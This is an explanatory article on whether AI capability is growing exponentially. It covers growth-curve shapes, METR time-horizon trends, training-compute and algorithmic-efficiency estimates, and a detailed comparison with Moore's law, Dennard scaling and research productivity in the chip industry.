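# Is AI capability growing exponentially, and how does its growth differ from Moore's law?

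## What would it mean for AI capability to grow exponentially?

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. People who say that AI is improving exponentially usually mean that some measure of what AI systems can do keeps doubling at a regular interval. They often compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The Indian Express makes this comparison in describing the best-known evidence, a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The chart tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon doubled roughly every seven months for years, and more recently every three to four months.

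An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does well on example data. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempts, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers and outside testers measure the trained model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks usually scored by the share solved. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, so it can show almost no further improvement.

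By November 2026 some researchers were claiming that growth was faster than exponential. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They concluded that its progress on well-specified tests had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, accepts the finding. It argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. Other researchers expect a plateau.

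Forecasts of AI capability depend heavily on which growth curve is right. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox started from a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, and assumed the horizon would keep doubling every seven months. AI would then first manage tasks that take a person a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. (The dates fit a week of 168 hours, not a working week of 40.) If the true starting value were 16 hours, every date would come only about three months earlier. But if the doubling time were 3.5 months, Fox's figure for the trend since 2024, every wait would halve and AI would manage year-long tasks around the end of 2028. This is why Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its current level. If the curve is about to flatten, AI may never manage year-long tasks.

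### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period, as savings are with compound interest. Linear growth instead adds the same amount each period, as when someone puts 100 dollars a month in a drawer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) starts from the rule that an exponentially growing quantity changes at a rate proportional to its current size, dA/dt = kA. The solution is A(t) = A₀·e^(kt), where A(t) is the quantity at time t, A₀ is its starting value, and k is a constant.

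The doubling time D is then constant and equals ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. With a doubling time of seven months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. The yearly factor is almost 11 for a doubling time of 3.5 months and about 1.4 for one of two years. Exponential growth can also be slow. A deposit at one per cent annual interest grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

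Growth is superexponential when the doubling time gets shorter, and many formulas produce this. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. At those rates the doubling time falls from 7.3 months to 3.8 and then 2.6. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²).

Such a bend is easy to miss. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a chart where steady exponential growth is a straight line, and the result looks pretty straight. Yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026 to date, so the doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Todd attributes most of this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing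 tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The sum of two steady exponentials with different rates grows superexponentially until the faster one dominates, so a shrinking doubling time is not in itself evidence of a feedback loop.

Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth, in which the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date T: A(t) = C / (T − t). Ord illustrates it with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes chips faster, and also run on those chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the formula would stop fitting before T. Superexponential growth also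 doesn't have to be hyperbolic. For example, e^(0.05t²) grows superexponentially but is finite at every date.

A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, starts out almost exponential, slows after its midpoint and flattens at a ceiling K. Its equation is dA/dt = kA·(1 − A/K), which is the exponential growth rate kA multiplied by the fraction of K not yet reached.

Analysts tell these shapes apart by using a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal factors (10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal amounts (10, 20, 30) as on an ordinary axis.

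| Growth | Formula | On an ordinary axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A₀ + kt | Straight line | Rises less and less steeply |
| Exponential | A₀·e^(kt) | Bends upward | Straight line |
| Superexponential | for example A₀·e^(ct²) | Bends upward | Bends upward |
| Hyperbolic | C / (T − t) | Bends upward to a vertical wall at T | Bends upward to a vertical wall at T |
| Logistic | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)·e^(−kt)) | S shape | Almost straight, then bends over and flattens |

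On an ordinary axis, every shape but the linear one starts by curving upward, so a chart of this kind reveals very little about which shape the growth has. A logarithmic axis also makes visible the assumption behind Cotra's extrapolation. On that axis, a switch from one exponential to a faster one appears as a line that steepens once and then runs straight, while superexponential growth appears as a line that keeps steepening. Only superexponential growth gives the very short forecasts, and a single year of growth at double the earlier pace fits both patterns.

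A single process may also follow several growth curves in turn. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, become superexponential while AI shortens each round of improvement, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling, as a logistic curve does.

### Why early data fit more than one curve

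We can compare an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles each period with a logistic curve that has the same starting value, the same growth constant k and a ceiling of 100.

| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After three periods, the gap between the exponential and logistic curves is about six per cent, which a measurement error of ten per cent would hide. After five periods, a careful observer might suspect that growth is slowing. By the seventh, the difference is obvious, but the logistic curve has already passed its midpoint and slowed. With a ceiling of 10,000 instead, the logistic value after seven periods is 126, against 128 for the exponential. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

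*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows the same problem with real data. It fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and finds a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had tried the same family of curves on earlier data and put the midpoint far in the future. The axis matters here too, because METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the time horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few newest models. Ge and colleagues write that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

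Ge and colleagues also consider the possibility that capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. They apply this idea to the abilities of the basic model and to the later technique of training models to reason through a problem in intermediate text before answering. They prove that a product of staggered logistic curves keeps climbing, at a gradually falling rate, until the last one levels off. With few data points, that climb can look like a single exponential. Whether it continues then depends on whether someone finds the next technology, which a curve fitted to past data cannot predict.

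*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data points left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This method is a fair test of whether growth has accelerated so far, but a weak test of whether it will eventually level off, because two curves that nearly coincide over the period on record will predict its data points about equally well.

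### Inputs, measured capability and usefulness

"AI is growing exponentially" can refer to AI's inputs (computation, money and the work of researchers), its measured capability (performance on benchmarks and similar tests), or its usefulness (the value of the work people do with it). These need not grow at the same rate.

Cotra's analysis of Anthropic illustrates how a large speedup in one input can produce a much smaller speedup in capability. She treats capability as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) multiplied by how much the methods get out of each operation, so the exponential growth rates of the two add. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps to its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for capability to advance twice as fast; Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need compute to test their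 ideas, and ideas get harder to find, so she guesses that AI would have to speed up researchers' labour about tenfold to double the pace of capability. She calls that number very uncertain, and it rests on a deliberately simple model.

Even if AI's measured capability is accelerating, its usefulness at work may lag behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam thinks this is because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. This does not refute the METR study of Anthropic, since Naam had little Anthropic data and the two analyses concern different quantities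 at different companies.

A small gain in a model's score can also produce a much larger gain in the work it completes. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job 35 per cent of the time. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes it 90 per cent of the time. Raising the score per step by a tenth therefore more than doubles the share of finished jobs.

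### What "twice as capable" requires

Growth "by the same factor" also requires a scale on which one value can meaningfully be a multiple of another. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so first and second may be a second or ten minutes apart. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. Weight, length and money are ratio scales. They have a true zero, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning.

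Exponential growth needs a ratio scale. A temperature that goes from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius seems to double at each step, but the same readings in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104, which do not double.

A ranking of AI models shows only their order. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks, is at best an interval scale. Its zero point is set by convention, so a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75. Time horizons measure task length in hours, so an eight-hour horizon is twice as long as a four-hour one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies such ratios to capability when it converts a seven-month doubling into AI systems "becoming over three times more capable each year". The arithmetic is correct for task length, but it holds for capability only if capability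 is proportional to task length, which METR's measurements do not establish.

The claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed requires only an interval scale. METR's published figure compares the gain in AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, from October 2025 to October 2026 with the gain over the previous twelve months. That comparison is valid only if a point at the top of the index stands for as much improvement as a point lower down.

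## What did Moore's law measure, and why did it last?

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, and that number clearly has a ratio scale. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon that holds many electronic components. Most of them are transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off.

### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). His claim was about the cost of each component on a chip. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But a chip with more components is more likely to have a defect that ruins it, and past a certain point so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. At any given time,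 therefore, a certain number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, and he recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that it had been about ten in 1962.

The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had doubled roughly every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975. (Doubling every year from one component in 1959 gives 65,536 in 1975.) He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. He had drawn his line through just five points, for the years 1959 to 1964 (Computer History Museum, *1965*), which were too few to rule out an S-curve.

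Moore's forecast had held up by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he broke down the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explain a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore credited that to the cleverness of engineers, who had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He saw no reason for the trends in chip area and line width to slow soon. But the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

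The arithmetic supports his claim, since 640-fold growth in sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years. This growth is also a real example of the pattern Ge and colleagues describe, in which the gains from several technologies multiply and growth slows when one of them levels off.

Moore also changed his definition. In 1965 he tracked the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, while in 1975 he charted the most complex chips on sale. Whether the law still holds depends on which definition we use.

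### Three trends with one name

People now use "Moore's law" to refer to the number of transistors on a chip, the speed and energy use of those transistors, and the amount of computation a dollar buys. The chip reference site WikiChip lists performance and clock frequency among the common misreadings of the law. The confusion did little harm for about three decades because all these measures improved together.

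Transistor counts have held up best. The industry names each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). When the 3-nanometre generation was the newest, the magazine Asterisk found that transistor density on the best chips was still growing exponentially. But it also reproduced figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies showing that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre generation, and then rose. By those figures, the law of 1975 has outlasted the law of 1965, which ended more than a decade ago.

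Speed and energy use followed a rule called Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in the early 1970s. The rule describes how both change when engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, for example to 0.7 times their old values.

- The transistor takes up half the area (0.7²), so twice as many fit on the chip.
- It switches in 0.7 times the old time, so it can run about 40 per cent faster.
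- The energy per switch is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Capacitance shrinks with length, so the energy falls to 0.7³, or about a third.
- Power is energy per switch times switches per second, and about a third times 1.4 is about a half.

The chip now has twice as many transistors, each using half the power, so it runs faster without giving off more heat. Moore had already written in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

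The rule failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, as *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) explains. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate, the part that controls it, passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off. This leakage was too small to matter in earlier generations, but by the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, it had become a significant part of total power. Lowering both voltages further would have made a chip of the same performance use more power. The insulating layer at the gate was also near its minimum thickness. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that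 the layer leaks significantly when less than seven atoms thick.

If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks and speeds up as before, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Chip makers avoided this by no longer raising the clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Asterisk dates the halt to 2004 and Shape of Code to 2007. Chip makers put the extra transistors into more processors per chip instead. Dennard and colleagues had calculated that, if the voltage still fell slightly, two more generations would allow four times as many processors for the same power, each about 32 per cent faster. Full Dennard scaling would have made each one twice as fast.

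Chips have kept improving by doing more operations at once and using less energy for each. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that the number of arithmetic operations AI chips perform per second has grown by 36 per cent a year. It attributes this to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and circuits designed for AI. Rahman's companion piece, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that operations per unit of energy double about every two years. Rahman wrote it before Nvidia, the dominant supplier, had shipped its recent Blackwell generation of chips.

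Price-performance has recently grown fastest. Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025 this ratio grew by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

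Twelve quarters and one big product launch are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling roughly every 1.7 years. For ordinary processors, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites an older estimate of 2.3 years per doubling.

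If the figures are right that computation is getting cheaper while transistors are not, designers must be getting more arithmetic out of each dollar's worth of transistors. Circuits specialised for AI are meant to do this. The training compute of leading AI models has grown much faster than computation per dollar, because developers also spend more on chips.

### Why the trend held

Most engineering involves trade-offs. A more powerful car engine, for example, usually burns more fuel. But while Dennard scaling lasted, shrinking transistors made them cheaper and faster and also reduced their power use. This gave customers good reasons to buy each new generation of chips, and their money helped pay for the next one.

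The industry also planned around the law. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore wrote his 1965 article partly to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex chips, and his forecast later became a guiding principle for the industry. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software. Different companies make these and must start work years ahead, so each takes a large risk if the others may not be ready.

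A shared roadmap reduces that risk by setting out which dimensions the industry expects to reach and when. When Dennard and colleagues simulated a future transistor in 2006, they took the thickness of its silicon layer from the industry's roadmap. Wikipedia's article on *Moore's law* calls the forecast "to some extent" a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A plan cannot remove a physical limit. Clock frequencies stopped rising even though every chip maker wanted them to keep rising. Asterisk reports that Paolo Gargini, who chairs the current version of the roadmap, expected photolithography (printing circuits with light) to reach its limits around 2029.

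Moore's law also lasted because companies put ever more research into each doubling. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures this increase. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. It assumes a constant growth rate of 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which is the same as doubling every two years. To estimate the effective number of researchers, it divides the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired.

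By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same. Each doubling therefore needed about 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. Had researchers stayed as productive as they were in 1971, the growth rate itself would have risen 18-fold. The exact factor depends on which spending counts as research on chips:

| Research spending counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
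|---|---|
| Each company's spending, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| All spending by specialist chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer companies | 26-fold |
| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold |

The Intel figure is weak evidence of how difficult research is, because it mostly reflects the company's own expansion. Intel was young in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's estimated research spending.

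An 18-fold rise over 43 years means that research effort doubled about every ten years, while the number of transistors doubled every two. Steady exponential growth can thus depend on exponentially growing effort, and a chart of transistor counts doesn't show that dependence. If the money or the supply of researchers had stopped growing, the doublings would probably have slowed down, even with no physical limit in sight.

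### What the critics dispute

Some critics object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), show how much the productivity estimate depends on this definition. Chips gained transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, so if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, researchers would have become about 64,000 times *more* productive. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that after 25 doublings, when a chip is over 30 million times as dense as at the start, it's not surprising that adding another 30 million times the original density takes more people than the first doubling did.

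This is a good objection to the paper's title, but a much weaker one to the claim that matters for Moore's law, that a constant number of researchers could not have kept the exponential going. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their finding is about exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea makes no difference to that narrower question.

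Their doubts about the count of researchers are more relevant. They start from the 8-fold estimate and suppose that half of the remaining research had nothing to do with packing more transistors onto a chip, and that the most talented engineers left for software companies, leaving the typical researcher a quarter as productive. Together, these assumptions cancel the 8-fold increase. Bloom and colleagues had tried to adjust for talent using pay, since less able researchers should earn less. But pay is a poor guide to talent. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, was an engineer earning only 1.22 times the average graduate's income.

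Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that effort really stayed constant. The science and technology blog Nintil repeated the calculation with only the equipment makers and TSMC, which manufactures chips designed by other companies. This excludes Intel's spending and most spending on chip design, but effective research still rose about 8-fold in only 20 years, from 1995 to 2015. The 18-fold figure is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that effort rose several-fold is strong. Nintil suggests that steady progress may always have needed exponentially growing effort, in which case the figures don't show that research has become worse.

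### Why twice the transistors was not twice as useful

Moore forecast what manufacturers could build cheaply, and treated when they should build it as a separate question. He thought large systems might sometimes be cheaper to assemble from smaller chips. He also expected much smaller gains for analogue circuits, such as those in radios, than for digital ones.

Even a computer's speed need not double when its number of transistors does. Asterisk reports that AI training runs spent at least 40 per cent of their time moving data to and from memory. If a 100-hour job spends 40 hours moving data, a chip that does arithmetic twice as fast with the same memory would cut the total only to 70 hours, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave 40. The imbalance has been getting worse. Over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply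 data, rose 30-fold. Programs that have to carry out their steps one after another faced a similar problem once clock frequencies stalled, because they cannot use the extra processors on a chip.

A computer's usefulness also depends on what its owner uses it for. An accountant gains almost nothing when a spreadsheet recalculates in a twentieth of a second instead of a tenth, but a weather forecaster gains a great deal when a model now finishes before the storm arrives. Economists try to measure such gains in money with quality-adjusted prices, which a transistor count cannot replace.

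Some of the largest gains came when chips became good and cheap enough for a new product. In 1965 Moore expected integrated circuits to lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. A chip with half the transistors that a mobile phone needs cannot run the phone at all. One doubling of the transistor count could therefore create a market, while the next made little difference to people who already owned the product.

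## What drives AI progress, and how does it differ from Moore's law?

Better chips account for only a small part of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, gives only 1.41-fold growth a year, so AI developers had to find the remaining factor of about 3.5 elsewhere each year. Over five years, training compute grows about 3,100-fold at this rate, of which Moore's law accounts for less than a factor of six.

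Developers found the rest in larger budgets, specialised chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI has separated the physical causes for large models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |

These rates multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data are incomplete for some models. Chip speed happens to have grown at the rate of Moore's law, but part of that growth came from circuits designed for AI.

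More chips and longer training runs both cost money, so we can also split the growth in training computation into growth in spending and growth in the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured fivefold. Performance per dollar outpaces Moore's law by only about 6 per cent a year, so most of the 3.5-fold gap between Moore's law and the growth in computation comes from spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has grown more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Even with this slower growth in costs, spending contributes more than twice as much to the growth rate of computation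 as performance per dollar does.

### The 3.4-month doubling

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, drew wide attention to this growth. It estimated that the compute used to train well-known AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold from AlexNet, which classified images, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law. OpenAI attributed the change mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest training runs still used hardware worth less than ten million dollars, so budgets could still grow considerably.

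The 3.4-month doubling did not last. Epoch AI found that training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, and after adding models up to May 2024, it recommended an estimate of four- to fivefold. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's, the largest run Epoch AI knows of.

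OpenAI's trend also ended with a few systems that were unusually large for their time. A later analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, quoted by Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treats such systems as a separate group. Their training compute started 100 to 1,000 times above the older trend in late 2015 and then doubled only every ten months.

### Getting more out of each operation

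Growth in training compute understates AI progress because developers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers measure this gain in algorithmic efficiency by how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the operations, the same training compute provides three times as much effective compute.

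Estimates of the yearly gain run from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets about 1.6-fold for a fixed model size and fixed data, which leaves out any gain from better data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and gets about sixfold, or about ninefold with another method, whose estimates range from threefold to fortyfold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that have reached each score with the least training compute so far. These models can learn from a larger model's output, and the estimate doesn't include the compute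 used to train the larger model.

These estimates rest on little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison to a full year gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. Epoch AI's article, which discusses this example, gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

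The three factors multiply, so we calculate each one's share by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of their product. The table rounds these shares to the nearest 5 per cent.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share if efficiency grows 3× | Share if efficiency grows 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5× | 45% | 30% |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49× | 15% | 10% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× or 10× | 40% | 60% |
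| Effective compute | about 16× or 52× | 100% | 100% |

Price-performance, the factor most like Moore's law, accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of the growth. Algorithmic efficiency is uncertain enough that it is unclear which factor contributes most.

The table treats the factors as independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation as the Transformer for the same performance at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the Transformer's advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 may therefore have come from two inventions whose benefits grow with scale: the Transformer, and a better balance between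 model size and the amount of training data. If so, researchers measured steady algorithmic progress mainly because computing budgets kept rising.

This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations. It also doesn't explain all AI progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its article appeared, without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

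### How long can budgets grow this fast?

If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year from a billion dollars today, it would reach about 500 billion in five years and more than six trillion in seven. Budgets can't grow this fast for long. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trend could last until 2030, when the largest models would need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that this spending could be justified if AI can automate significant tasks in the economy. Growth this fast has few precedents. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compares fourfold yearly growth with the peak rates of mobile phone adoption (twofold), solar installation (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold).

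Several things could slow the growth before money runs out:

- **Longer runs.** A run that takes too long loses to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018 and that this could end around 2027. Developers could make up for it by using more chips.
- **The supply of chips.** The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, only half as fast as training compute. Leading developers can outgrow the supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* expects this to work for a few more years, after which their growth would depend on total production. The industry's capital spending is already close to a trillion dollars a year.
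- **Construction time.** Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* guesses that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use. On the trend of 2025, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030. With longer lead times, the date moves to about 2035.

If budgets and run lengths stopped growing but chips kept improving at the recent rate, training compute would grow 1.49-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly concludes that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that took six years would then take 20 to 25.

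How much this would slow AI progress depends on algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year regardless, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is a little over half the present pace on a logarithmic scale. But researchers need computation to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which experiments are the only input to better algorithms:

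dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the computation spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the more quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. They combine this with the observation that time horizons and computation both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of computation would therefore halve that of the time horizon.

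If budgets stayed flat, all research computation might grow at only a quarter of its old exponential rate. On this model, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 28 months, slightly slower than Moore's law. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections to model a milder slowdown, starting in about 2028. In that case, AI would first complete month-long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

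The model excludes, by design, the possibility that AI systems take over the research and make up for scarce computation. If human researchers were added as an input, halving the growth of computation would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, instead of 50.

### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it does, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of training compute C, provided developers divide the computation well between model size and data:

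L = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

| Training compute | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 89% |
| 100× | 79% |
| 1,000× | 71% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% |

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero, since no model can predict human writing perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the formula, so that only the loss above it follows a power law. It treats the formula as a local description of experiments, because the exponent differs from one setting to another.

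If compute grows fivefold a year and the exponent is 0.05, the loss falls by about 8 per cent a year. Halving the loss requires 20 doublings of compute, which would take nearly nine years at the current pace and 40 years at the pace of Moore's law.

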